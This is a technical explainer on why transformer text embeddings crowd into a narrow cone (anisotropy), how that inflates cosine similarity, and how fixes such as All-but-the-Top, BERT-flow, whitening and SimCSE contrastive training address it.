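# Why transformer text embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, and why long texts crowd most

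## Text embeddings, cosine similarity and the narrow cone

A text embedding is a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, that represents a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. An encoder is the model that produces it, and nearly all current encoders are transformers, the family of neural networks that includes today's large language models. A good encoder gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can compare two texts by measuring the angle between their vectors. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists web search, question answering, recommendation and clustering among the uses of embeddings, along with retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches passages from a collection and gives them to a language model before it answers.

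Many transformers, however, crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, a condition researchers call anisotropy. As a result, unrelated texts score as similar. Scores also tend to rise as texts get longer.

People use embeddings despite these defects because they are fast. BERT, a transformer that Google researchers published in 2018, can score the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes 49,995,000 runs of the model. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimate in *Sentence-BERT* that this would take about 65 hours on one graphics card. With embeddings, the model runs only once per sentence. Embedding all 10,000 sentences takes about 5 seconds, and computing the cosine similarities adds a hundredth of a second.

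### From tokens to one vector

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two models with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In the smaller model, each token has a vector of 768 numbers that passes through 12 layers. Before the first layer, the vector depends only on the token and its position in the input. Each layer then replaces it with a new vector that also depends on the surrounding text. A token embedding is the vector the model holds for a token at a given layer.

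The mixing happens in self-attention, the central operation of the transformer design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results), then divides each dot product by the square root of the key's dimension to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes the weights as how important every other token is for a token's next vector.

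Several such operations, or heads, run side by side in each layer. The layer adds their combined output to the old vector, rescales the sum, and passes every token separately through a small feed-forward network. Vaswani and colleagues already noted that averaging over positions reduces resolution, and they used multiple heads to counteract this.

In BERT, the average for each token includes every token in the text. In GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, it includes only that token and the ones before it.

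The transformer produces one vector per token, and pooling turns these into a single vector for the whole text. Mean pooling averages the token embeddings of the last layer, and Reimers and Gurevych made it their default. First-token pooling takes the vector of [CLS], a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. Devlin and colleagues intended this vector as a summary for classification, and they warned in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training.

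In a left-to-right model, the first token's vector cannot represent the whole text because it cannot depend on anything after it. Developers usually use the last token's vector instead, often that of an end-of-text marker, because only that position draws on the whole input. But *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that the end marker's vector depends heavily on the tokens near it, which biases the embedding of a long text towards its ending. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes the last token as an information bottleneck and reports that performance with last-token pooling falls sharply as inputs get longer, more than with mean pooling. Training can evidently make up for much of this, since Zhang and colleagues use last-token pooling and their largest model had the best multilingual benchmark score of those they compared in June 2025.

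### What unrelated texts ought to score

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is the ratio of their dot product to the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Stretching a vector does not change it. Many encoders therefore scale every embedding to length 1, after which the cosine is simply the dot product. (The length of a vector has nothing to do, at this point, with the length of the text.)

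Random vectors provide a baseline for judging whether a cosine score is high. Vaswani and colleagues note that if two vectors have d independent components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d. Each vector has a length close to √d, so dividing the dot product by both lengths gives a cosine with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With 768 dimensions that is 0.036, so about 95% of random pairs lie within about 4 degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.3, which sounds low, would be more than eight standard deviations above the mean.

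Some encoders come close to this. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured nineteen encoders on sentences from seven datasets. Random pairs of sentences had a mean cosine of 0.016 under all-mpnet-base, a model trained for sentence similarity. Under GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with mean pooling, the mean cosine was 0.996, which corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees.

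Anisotropy means that the embeddings are spread unevenly over directions and the mean cosine of unrelated pairs is well above 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) applied the image of a cone, which was already in use, to language models.

A toy case produces the cone with very little machinery. Let every vector be the sum of a shared part of length a, the same for all, and an individual part of length b. The individual parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another, so as far as they go the texts have nothing in common. The dot product of any two vectors is then a², since every other term vanishes, and each vector has squared length a² + b². Any two have the cosine

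a² / (a² + b²)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the cosine similarity is 0.9. Every vector lies about 18 degrees from the shared direction and about 26 degrees from every other vector, so the vectors lie on the surface of the cone, with none along its axis. In 768 dimensions, only 767 individual parts can be exactly perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, but random directions are so nearly perpendicular that the formula holds approximately for millions of vectors.

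### The average over all pairs

Studies seldom stop at one pair. They average the cosine over all pairs in a collection, and an identity shows what that average consists of. Take n vectors x₁, …, xₙ of length 1, with sum s. Multiplying out s · s gives the dot product of every vector with every vector. The n products of a vector with itself are each 1, and the other n(n − 1) are the cosines of the pairs, each counted twice. If H is their mean, then s · s = n + n(n − 1)H, and so

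H = (s · s − n) / (n(n − 1))

The average vector is s/n, and for large n the right-hand side is almost exactly its squared length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) builds its analysis on this formula. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation, solved for the average vector, in a proof about pooling. The formula also saves computation: a million texts form about 500 billion pairs, but finding their mean cosine takes only one pass to add up the vectors.

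Published figures support the identity. For each layer of three models trained on program code, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports the mean cosine of random pairs and the length of the average vector as a fraction of the average vector length. If the vectors are similar in length, the mean cosine should be roughly the square of that fraction. For the model StarEncoder, the fraction runs from 0.97 to 0.99 over the layers, so its square runs from 0.94 to 0.98, which matches the reported range of mean cosines.

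Averaging vectors keeps what they have in common, while the parts that point in random directions cancel. The average of n random unit vectors has a squared length of only about 1/n. The shared part may be a constant offset that the model adds to every text, or it may come from a common subject or style. The identity covers all of these because it refers only to directions. Parupudi found a mean of 0.016 for all-mpnet-base on mixed sentences, but Liu and Shu got 0.111 from a version of the same encoder on comments from two forums about American politics. Much of that difference probably comes from the shared subject rather than the encoder.

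### Three simple measures

The most common measure of anisotropy, as *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) confirms, is the random-pair cosine, the average cosine between randomly drawn pairs of words or texts. It estimates H from a sample. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) drew 250,000 pairs and attributed differences from earlier results, some of which used 1,000 pairs, to sampling noise. That explanation is hard to accept for large differences. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

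Their other objection is much stronger. The random-pair cosine tracks the average vector, so it measures almost nothing about the shape of the cloud around that average. Subtracting the average from every vector, which is called centering, brings the cosine to about 0 whatever the shape. Rudman and colleagues give the example of points in a plane, centered on the origin, with a variance of 75 along one axis and 1 along the other. The points lie nearly on a line, yet their random-pair cosine is about 0, the same as if they were spread evenly. Conversely, a perfectly round cloud far from the origin has a random-pair cosine near 1.

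Mean pairwise distance is one minus the mean cosine over all pairs in a collection, so it carries the same information and has the same weakness. It also has a second weakness in practice, because researchers often compute it on a corpus or document whose texts are actually related. A low value can then reflect the encoder or the material. Gao and colleagues held the material fixed by embedding the same sentences with three encoders. The distance settled near 0.8 for all-mpnet, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.2 for e5-large.

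Another approach measures how the variance divides among directions. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in order of the variance along them, and the leading components' share of the variance shows how far a few directions dominate. This measure detects the elongated cloud that the random-pair cosine misses, but it ignores the average vector. In the toy case above, the shared part is the same for every text and so has no variance. The leading component of a large collection would therefore hold a tiny share of the variance even though every pair scored 0.9. The result also depends on how many components one counts, which makes spaces of different dimension hard to compare.

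Some analyses compute the leading directions around the origin instead of around the average vector, and this choice can greatly change the share that the first direction holds. When Liu and Shu ran the language model DeBERTa-v3 on their forum comments, the first direction held 32% of the variance around the average but 92.5% of the total squared length around the origin. The second figure nearly equals the model's random-pair cosine of 0.924, as expected when the leading direction is mostly the average vector.

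Rudman and colleagues call a cloud of embeddings isotropic if it has equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. The location of its average doesn't matter, so a tight cone can be isotropic. Their measure, IsoScore, is 0 when all variance lies along one line and 1 when it is equal in every direction. If k of n dimensions share all the variance equally, the score is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Later work sometimes reports both average cosine and IsoScore. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses average cosine to measure how separable individual vectors are and IsoScore to measure how fully they use the space.

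The two kinds do not always occur together in real encoders. These are some of Parupudi's measurements. The variance share is that of the single largest coordinate, which is closely related to the first principal component's share.

| Encoder | Pooling | Random-pair cosine | Variance in largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | mean | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | mean | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | mean | 0.696 | 0.2% |
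| Qwen2.5-7B | last token | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| BERT-base | mean | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| BGE-large | [CLS] | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | mean | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large has a higher baseline than Qwen2.5-7B, and its variance is far more evenly spread.

### What a high baseline spoils

E5-large is also a good encoder, even though two random sentences score about 0.7. The toy case explains why. If two texts are related, their individual parts have a cosine r instead of 0, and the cosine of the whole vectors is (a² + b²r)/(a² + b²), or 0.9 + 0.1r with the numbers used before. Scores that would have run from 0 to 1 now run from 0.9 to 1, in the same order. The accidental spread among unrelated texts also shrinks by a factor of ten, so related texts are as easy to distinguish from unrelated ones as before.

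A search engine needs only the order of the similarity scores. Parupudi compared cosine with eighteen other similarity measures. For the ten encoders with evenly spread variance, including E5-large, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the reference labels by 0.001 on average. Gao and colleagues also describe their three encoders as broadly comparable in practical tasks, despite the gap between cosines of 0.2 and 0.8.

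The argument assumes that every text has the same proportion of shared to individual part. If the proportion varies, an unrelated pair can score higher than a related one. For example, two unrelated texts with a = 3 and b = 1 score 0.9, while two related texts with a = b = 1 and individual parts at r = 0.5 score only 0.75. The argument also does not cover GPT-2, where the dominant direction varies from text to text instead of adding a constant.

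Fixed thresholds fare worse, because a threshold makes sense only for the encoder that produced the cosines. Zhang and colleagues generated about 150 million pairs of texts as training data and kept about 12 million with a cosine above 0.7 for the final stage. With E5-large, a random pair of sentences scores roughly 0.7, so a large share of mismatched pairs would pass, whereas hardly any would with all-mpnet-base. Ethayarajh makes the same point about a word's vectors in different contexts. Even an average cosine of 0.95 among them means they are unusually far apart if any two random words average 0.99.

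Comparisons of average cosines are the easiest to misread, because they compare the baselines themselves. If one collection has a mean cosine of 0.90 and another 0.94, the texts in the second may be more alike in content, or their embeddings may only have a larger shared part relative to the individual part. In the toy case, the mean rises from 0.90 to 0.94 when the shared part grows from three to four times the individual part, even though the individual parts remain unrelated. Studies from 2023 onwards that compared embeddings of short and long texts found that text length can change this proportion.

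## The cone is found in word vectors and language models, 2017 to 2019

Researchers first found a shared part of this kind in static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Skip-gram, a variant of the word2vec method, learns these vectors by predicting which words occur near one another. GloVe, the main alternative, fits them to counts of words occurring together. The simplest way to embed a sentence was to average its word vectors, which enlarges any shared part relative to the rest.

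Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, observed that these averages had "huge components along semantically meaningless directions". Their remedy starts with a weighted average, in which a word w gets the weight

a / (a + p(w))

where p(w) is the word's share of all running text and a is about 0.001. A word that makes up 5% of text gets a weight of 0.02, and a one-in-a-million word gets 0.999. The method then finds the unit vector u along which the sentence vectors have the largest total squared length, and replaces each sentence vector v with v − (u · v)u, which has no component along u.

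Arora and colleagues measure squared length from the origin, so when the vectors share a large component, u points almost along their average. Removing u differs slightly from centering. Suppose one vector has 3 units along the shared direction and another has 1. Centering subtracts the average of 2 from both and leaves 1 and −1, whereas removing u leaves 0 in both.

With GloVe vectors, the method raised the correlation with human similarity scores from 0.527 to 0.717 on the 2015 edition of a standard set of sentence tests, and from 0.525 to 0.562 on the 2012 edition. On the 2015 tests, it also beat a recurrent neural network trained on paraphrases, which scored 0.639.

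These gains combine the effects of the weighting and the projection. In *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*, Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2020) separated the two by also removing the leading direction from plain averages. The weighted version's lead shrank but remained statistically significant, so the projection evidently helps without the weighting. In *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings*, Ethayarajh (2018) subtracted part of each of five leading directions, with a larger fraction for the stronger ones, instead of removing one entirely. That change alone improved on the 2017 method by about 5%.

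### A cone without context

Arora and colleagues derived their weights by assuming that word vectors point roughly evenly in all directions. Mimno and Thompson showed in the same year, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, that this is badly wrong for skip-gram. They trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words on Wikipedia text and sampled 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands. All the sampled vectors had a large positive dot product with their average.

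This happens because of how skip-gram learns. It trains a word vector and a context vector for each word, and users normally keep only the word vector. Training pulls a word vector towards the context vectors of words that occur nearby and pushes it away from those of a few randomly drawn words, called negative samples. The strength of each pull or push depends on how wrong the model's prediction is. At the start, all dot products are near 0, so the model gives every pair a probability of about 0.5, and each negative sample pushes as hard as a true neighbor pulls. With five negative samples per neighbor, the pushes total five times the pull.

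The word vectors and context vectors therefore move into opposite regions, and the pushes weaken until they balance the pulls. For the word "tuesday", Mimno and Thompson recorded an average pull of 0.693 and an average push of 0.138 per negative sample, almost exactly a fifth as much. When they raised the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, the word vectors' average dot product with their mean rose. Ten random starts gave indistinguishable results. GloVe showed no such cone, and its rare words pointed away from the average of the sampled words.

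The cone did little harm to skip-gram's performance on word-similarity tests. Subtracting the average vector lowered its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and raised it from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

### All-but-the-Top

Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, got more from a fuller correction, which they applied to the word vectors themselves instead of to sentence averages. It has three steps:

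1. Compute the average μ of all the word vectors and subtract it from each, so that v becomes ṽ = v − μ.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centered vectors, in order of variance.
3. Remove the first D of them: v′ = ṽ − (u₁ · ṽ)u₁ − … − (u_D · ṽ)u_D.

As a rule of thumb, D is about a hundredth of the dimension, or 3 for vectors of 300 numbers. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which applies the procedure to vectors from language models, prints step 3 with v instead of ṽ inside the brackets. Following that formula as printed leaves every vector with the same component, −(uᵢ · μ), along each removed direction. Using the centered vector ṽ makes that component zero.

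Centering (step 1) removes the constant offset that produces a high random-pair cosine, while the projections (step 3) shorten the cloud of vectors along the directions in which it is elongated around its average. Mu and Viswanath found both defects in word vectors. The average vector was up to half as long as a typical word vector, which implies a random-pair cosine of at most about 0.25 by the identity for the mean cosine. The leading directions partly reflected how frequent a word is, which has little to do with its meaning.

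The correction helped GloVe most. Its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.464 to 0.520 on a test of rare words, and from 0.408 to 0.450 on SimLex, a test that distinguishes similar words from merely associated ones. It fell from 0.770 to 0.744 on RG65, but that test has only 65 word pairs, so the drop may be noise. Word2vec's correlation rose by about 0.01 on average over seven such tests. These gains are modest for a defect that sounds serious, but the correction takes almost no computation.

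### ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

By 2019, models that give a word a different vector in each context had largely displaced static vectors. That year Ethayarajh measured three such models: 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2, and ELMo, an earlier model with two recurrent layers that read text in both directions. The input sentences came from the similarity tests of 2012 to 2016, which use the same words in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in a sentence about running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts and estimated each layer's random-pair cosine from 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences.

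Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores context and position, had a random-pair cosine near 0. In GPT-2, the cosine between two random words was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in the other models too, although BERT's penultimate layer had a much higher random-pair cosine than its final one.

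Ethayarajh's main interest was how much a word's vector depends on context. For a word with n occurrences, whose vectors in a given layer are x₁, …, xₙ, the self-similarity is the mean cosine over all pairs of occurrences:

SelfSim = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ cos(xⱼ, xₖ), summed over all j ≠ k

A word's self-similarity is 1 if context makes no difference to its vector. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, even a self-similarity of 0.95 means strong dependence on context, because two occurrences of the same word are typically about 18 degrees apart and two random words only about 8. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine between random words in the same layer, which turns 0.95 into −0.04 in this example.

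After the correction, self-similarity fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, and Ethayarajh described GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest self-similarity scores, although they have few distinct senses. This suggests that the variety of a word's contexts affects its self-similarity more than its number of meanings does.

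Subtracting the baseline B corrects the scale's zero point but also lowers its maximum from 1 to 1 − B. In the toy case with a shared and an individual part, two occurrences whose individual parts have a cosine of r get an adjusted score of r(1 − B). With a baseline of 0.99, even a word whose vector never changed would score 0.01. The rising baseline itself therefore causes part of the fall in adjusted scores in higher layers, and probably most of it in GPT-2's last layer. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 − B would recover r in the toy case.

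A second measure, intra-sentence similarity, is the average cosine between the words of a sentence and the mean of their vectors, again minus the baseline. It rose through ELMo's layers, generally fell through BERT's but stayed positive, and was close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2. Ethayarajh interpreted BERT's result as showing that words in the same sentence remain more alike than random words. But the mean includes the vector of the word being compared with it. Ten mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.32 with their mean, even though the cosine between any two of them is 0, so a positive result is weak evidence that the words are alike.

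Ethayarajh also estimated how well one static vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. After a similar baseline correction, the first principal component explained, on average, less than 5% of the variance across a word's occurrences. A figure this low must measure variance around the word's average vector, because the same share measured around the origin would be at least as large as the word's self-similarity (for vectors of equal length). The figure therefore excludes the average itself, which is the most obvious static replacement. Static vectors can perform well. Those that Ethayarajh extracted from BERT's first layer scored 0.315 on SimLex, compared with 0.194 for GloVe.

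Ethayarajh concluded that the cone is a property of the whole space, because it contains the vectors of all words in a layer, and that it is inherent in contextualization or at least a by-product of it. Both conclusions were reasonable given the measurements, but later researchers contested them. Some traced the high cosines to rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates with very large values, and others looked for causes in training. The 2019 comparison could not show whether contextualization causes the cone, because moving from a model's input layer to a higher one adds both depth and context. Skip-gram had also already produced a cone, although it gives each word the same vector in every context.

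### The old correction in 2026

Researchers still use the correction designed for word vectors. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, mapped 120,323 transportation papers from 34 journals with SPECTER2, an encoder that turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. The median cosine between two papers was 0.833. Choi subtracted the average embedding, projected out the leading principal direction and rescaled each coordinate to equal variance, after which the median was −0.010. (Choi credits the procedure to Arora and colleagues, but apart from the rescaling it is that of Mu and Viswanath.)

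The new median is weak evidence that the embeddings improved, since centering alone brings the average cosine to about 0. Centering must have caused most of the change, though Choi calls the projection the decisive step. Choi's reason is that the leading direction encodes the average of the corpus, but centering had already removed that average, and the leading direction held only 9.6% of the variance.

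The practical results were mixed. Choi tested whether authors who had written similar papers but had not yet worked together would later collaborate. Raw SPECTER2 embeddings were one to two percentage points more precise in this test than the final version, which combined the corrected embeddings with information about subject and journal. Choi's explanation is that the test uses only each author's nearest neighbors, and crowding does not change their order. The correction did matter in another part of the project, which linked authors only if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.60, because most pairs of raw paper embeddings would have exceeded that threshold.

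## Repairing sentence vectors, and doubts that the cone was the fault, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 Reimers and Gurevych found that BERT's unmodified vectors were worse at comparing sentences than the static word vectors BERT had displaced. They tested several ways of embedding a sentence on seven collections of sentence pairs: the yearly similarity tests from 2012 to 2016, STS-B, and SICK-R. Each pair has a human rating of relatedness, on a scale that runs up to 5. They scored each method by Spearman's correlation between the pairs' ranking by cosine similarity and their ranking by human rating. The score is 1 if the rankings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

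Averaged GloVe vectors scored 61.3 over the seven collections. Averaging BERT's last layer gave 54.8, and using its [CLS] vector gave 29.2.

A high baseline alone cannot explain these scores, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the cosines. The cone can lower the scores only if the shared part makes up more of some sentence vectors than others, or if a few directions that have little to do with meaning dominate the differences between sentences.

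BERT's [CLS] vector did worst by cosine similarity, but it still contained useful information about sentences. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) report in *SimCSE* that simple classifiers averaged 84.7% accuracy over seven tasks with BERT's [CLS] vector and 81.5% with averaged GloVe vectors. A classifier can learn to ignore an offset shared by all the vectors and to give some coordinates more weight than others, which cosine similarity cannot do.

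Reimers and Gurevych solved the problem with further training. Their method, Sentence-BERT, embeds two sentences as u and v with the same model, joins u, v and the absolute differences |u − v| into one vector, and trains a classifier to predict from it whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pass over about a million labeled pairs took less than 20 minutes and raised the average score to 74.9. The training objective has no term for how unrelated sentences spread out. Because the method requires labels, other researchers looked for repairs that could work without them.

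### BERT-flow

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, blamed the shape of the embedding space. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and the probability it gives to a word x in a context c depends on the dot product of a context vector h and a word vector w. In a well-trained model this dot product is roughly

h · w ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ

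The first term, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the word and the context occur together than they would by chance. The second depends only on how common the word is, and the third only on the context. Contexts that suit the same words are drawn towards the same word vectors, so similar contexts should end up with similar vectors. But the second term means that word frequency also affects the vectors.

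Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in BERT's table of word vectors. The hundred most frequent words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for words ranked beyond 5,000. The rarer words also lay farther from their three nearest neighbors, at a mean distance of 1.30 compared with 0.77. They concluded that the space has "holes" around rare words, where meaning is poorly defined, and that averaging can place a sentence in one of them. The evidence is thin because it concerns word vectors rather than sentence embeddings, and because most of the extra distance reflects the greater length of the vectors. As a share of average vector length, the distance to the neighbors rises only from about 81% to 90%.

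Their repair, BERT-flow, leaves BERT unchanged and learns an invertible map f from a standard Gaussian cloud, which is perfectly round and has no holes, to the cloud of sentence embeddings. To use it, one runs the map backwards and compares the resulting Gaussian vectors. Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the observed embeddings:

log p(u) = log p_Z(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(u)/∂u|

Here p_Z is the Gaussian density. The first term is largest when the reversed map sends every embedding to the origin, where the Gaussian is densest. The second term prevents that collapse because it falls when the reversed map shrinks the space around u.

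Li and colleagues kept the map invertible by building it from layers that split a vector into two parts. Each layer leaves the first part unchanged and adds to the second an amount that a small neural network computes from the first. Subtracting the same amount undoes the step. The map can be trained on sentences without ratings.

Li and colleagues tested the smaller BERT model in several versions. The averages over their seven scores are:

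- 56.2 with BERT's last layer alone
- 63.7 with the average of two layers
- 65.4 with two layers and a flow fitted to sentences from the entailment data
- 69.6 with two layers and a flow fitted to the sentences of each test

Adding a second layer helped more than either flow did. (Li and colleagues describe it as the last two layers, but Gao, Yao and Chen list almost the same figures under the average of the first and last layers.)

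Simpler corrections came close to BERT-flow on STS-B. BERT's last layer alone scored 47.3. Subtracting the average and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised this to 55.5. Removing the six leading directions as well gave 63.5, and BERT-flow gave 65.6. The first correction already brings the average cosine between random pairs to about 0, which removes the cone in its simplest sense, but it accounts for less than half of BERT-flow's gain over the uncorrected vectors. Li and colleagues call their results "much better" than those of the simpler methods, but BERT-flow scored only about two points higher than the best of them.

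As well as reducing the crowding, the flow made BERT's cosines depend less on shared wording, which had influenced them too much. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into another, so "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" are close by this measure despite their opposite meanings. On STS-B, BERT's cosines had a correlation of −50 with edit distance, compared with −25 for the human ratings. After the flow, the correlation for BERT's cosines was −28.

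### Whitening

In 2021 Su and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no neural network. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which uses it to choose training data, writes out the steps for N embeddings x₁, …, x_N, taken as row vectors:

1. Compute the average μ and the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ(xᵢ − μ).
2. Factor C as UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each.
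3. Set W = UΛ^(−1/2) and replace each embedding with x̃ = (x − μ)W.

The third step splits each embedding into components along the principal directions and divides each component by the standard deviation along that direction. A deviation of 10 along a direction with variance 100 becomes 1, the same as a deviation of 1 along a direction with variance 1. Since WᵀCW is the identity matrix, the new embeddings have equal variance in every direction and their components are uncorrelated. They are therefore isotropic in the strict sense of Rudman and colleagues, and their average is zero.

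*WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives the same transformation without the factor 1/N. That stretches all the vectors equally and leaves the cosines unchanged.

Whitening shrinks the strong directions, whereas Mu and Viswanath's All-but-the-Top deletes them. Whitening also magnifies the weak directions, which may be mostly noise. Users can drop the weakest by keeping only the first columns of W, which also saves storage. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, whitening fails because some variances are exactly zero and it would have to divide by zero.

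Gao, Yao and Chen reran both methods under the same conditions, fitting each to sentences from the entailment data. BERT-flow averaged 66.6 on the seven similarity tests and whitening averaged 66.3. This near-tie counts against the theory that led to BERT-flow, because whitening only shifts, rotates and stretches the cloud of embeddings. It cannot fill holes, yet it did almost as well as a neural network that fits the embeddings to a smooth Gaussian.

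### SimCSE

Gao, Yao and Chen themselves changed the encoder. Their method, SimCSE, uses contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. For the i-th sentence in a batch of N, with embedding hᵢ and the embedding hᵢ⁺ of its match, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all N matches in the batch, so the fraction is the probability of picking the right one. The temperature τ sets how much a difference in cosine counts. At SimCSE's temperature of 0.05, a cosine lead of 0.1 makes one candidate e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another.

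The unsupervised version needs no labeled pairs because each sentence serves as its own match. During training, transformers normally use dropout, which sets a random tenth of the values inside the network to zero. Sending a sentence through the model twice therefore gives two slightly different embeddings, which form the matching pair. Gao, Yao and Chen trained BERT this way on a million Wikipedia sentences. It scored 76.3 on average, higher than Sentence-BERT, which had used labels.

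The supervised version uses the entailment data to match each sentence with one that it entails, and adds a sentence that contradicts it to the texts to push away. It scored 81.6.

To explain the gains, Gao, Yao and Chen used two measures from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of matching texts. Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖x − y‖²) over random pairs of texts. Lower values are better for both. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so both can be written in terms of cosines:

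alignment = average of 2 − 2 cos(x, x⁺), over matching pairs

uniformity = log of the average of exp(4 cos(x, y) − 4), over random pairs

If every random pair has the same cosine B, uniformity is 4B − 4. It is 0 when all embeddings coincide and −4 when they are all perpendicular. Uniformity can also reveal an elongated cloud even when the mean cosine does not show it. If half of the embeddings point one way along a line and half the other way, their mean cosine is about 0, but their uniformity is about −0.69, far from −4.

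Gao, Yao and Chen also argue mathematically that contrastive training flattens the spectrum, dividing the total squared length of the embeddings more evenly among directions. Their argument uses S, the sum of the entries in the table of cosines between all m embeddings. With many texts in the batch, the part of the loss that pushes texts apart is at least S/(τm²), so reducing it lowers an upper limit on S. They cite a theorem that, if all the cosines are positive, S is at least as large as the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the squared length along the leading direction. The eigenvalues always add up to m, so reducing the largest would leave more for the others.

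The second step proves less than it appears to, because its upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, S, is looser than one that holds without any training. The largest eigenvalue can never exceed m, since no eigenvalue is negative and they add up to m. The m diagonal entries are each 1, so S is greater than m whenever all the cosines are positive. A lower bound is more useful. The largest eigenvalue is at least S/m, so the leading direction holds at least S/m² of the total squared length, which is roughly the mean cosine. A high random-pair cosine therefore forces an uneven spectrum. Contrastive training can remove this obstacle, but the argument does not guarantee that the spectrum becomes flat.

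Measurements do show some flattening. The singular values of SimCSE's embeddings fall off more slowly than BERT's.

### How temperature affects the baseline

Contrastive training does not always produce a low baseline, because the loss depends only on the gaps between the matching text's cosine and the others, scaled by τ. Adding the same amount to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the loss by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. The baseline matters only indirectly, because no cosine can exceed 1 and a high baseline leaves less room for the gaps.

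Suppose the matching text has a cosine of 1 and the other N − 1 texts all have a cosine of B. The probability of the match reaches 99% when

1 − B = τ ln(99(N − 1))

For SimCSE's unsupervised BERT model, with τ = 0.05 and batches of 64, the gap must be at least 0.44, so B can be at most 0.56. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained the E5 encoders on about 270 million pairs of texts, with batches of 32,768 and a much lower temperature, τ = 0.01. At that temperature a gap of 0.15 is enough, despite the far larger batches, so unrelated texts can have cosines of 0.85 while the loss is close to zero. Real matches score below 1, which lowers both limits. Once the gap is wide enough, the loss barely pushes unrelated texts apart, so training does little to lower the baseline further.

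This explains how E5-large can keep a random-pair cosine of about 0.7, but not why the value is 0.7 rather than 0.5 or 0.2, since the loss allows all three. The starting model probably matters, because E5 starts from models like BERT, whose sentence vectors already crowd together. Wang and colleagues write that "the absolute similarity scores do not enable an easy interpretation" and evaluate similarity by rank correlation.

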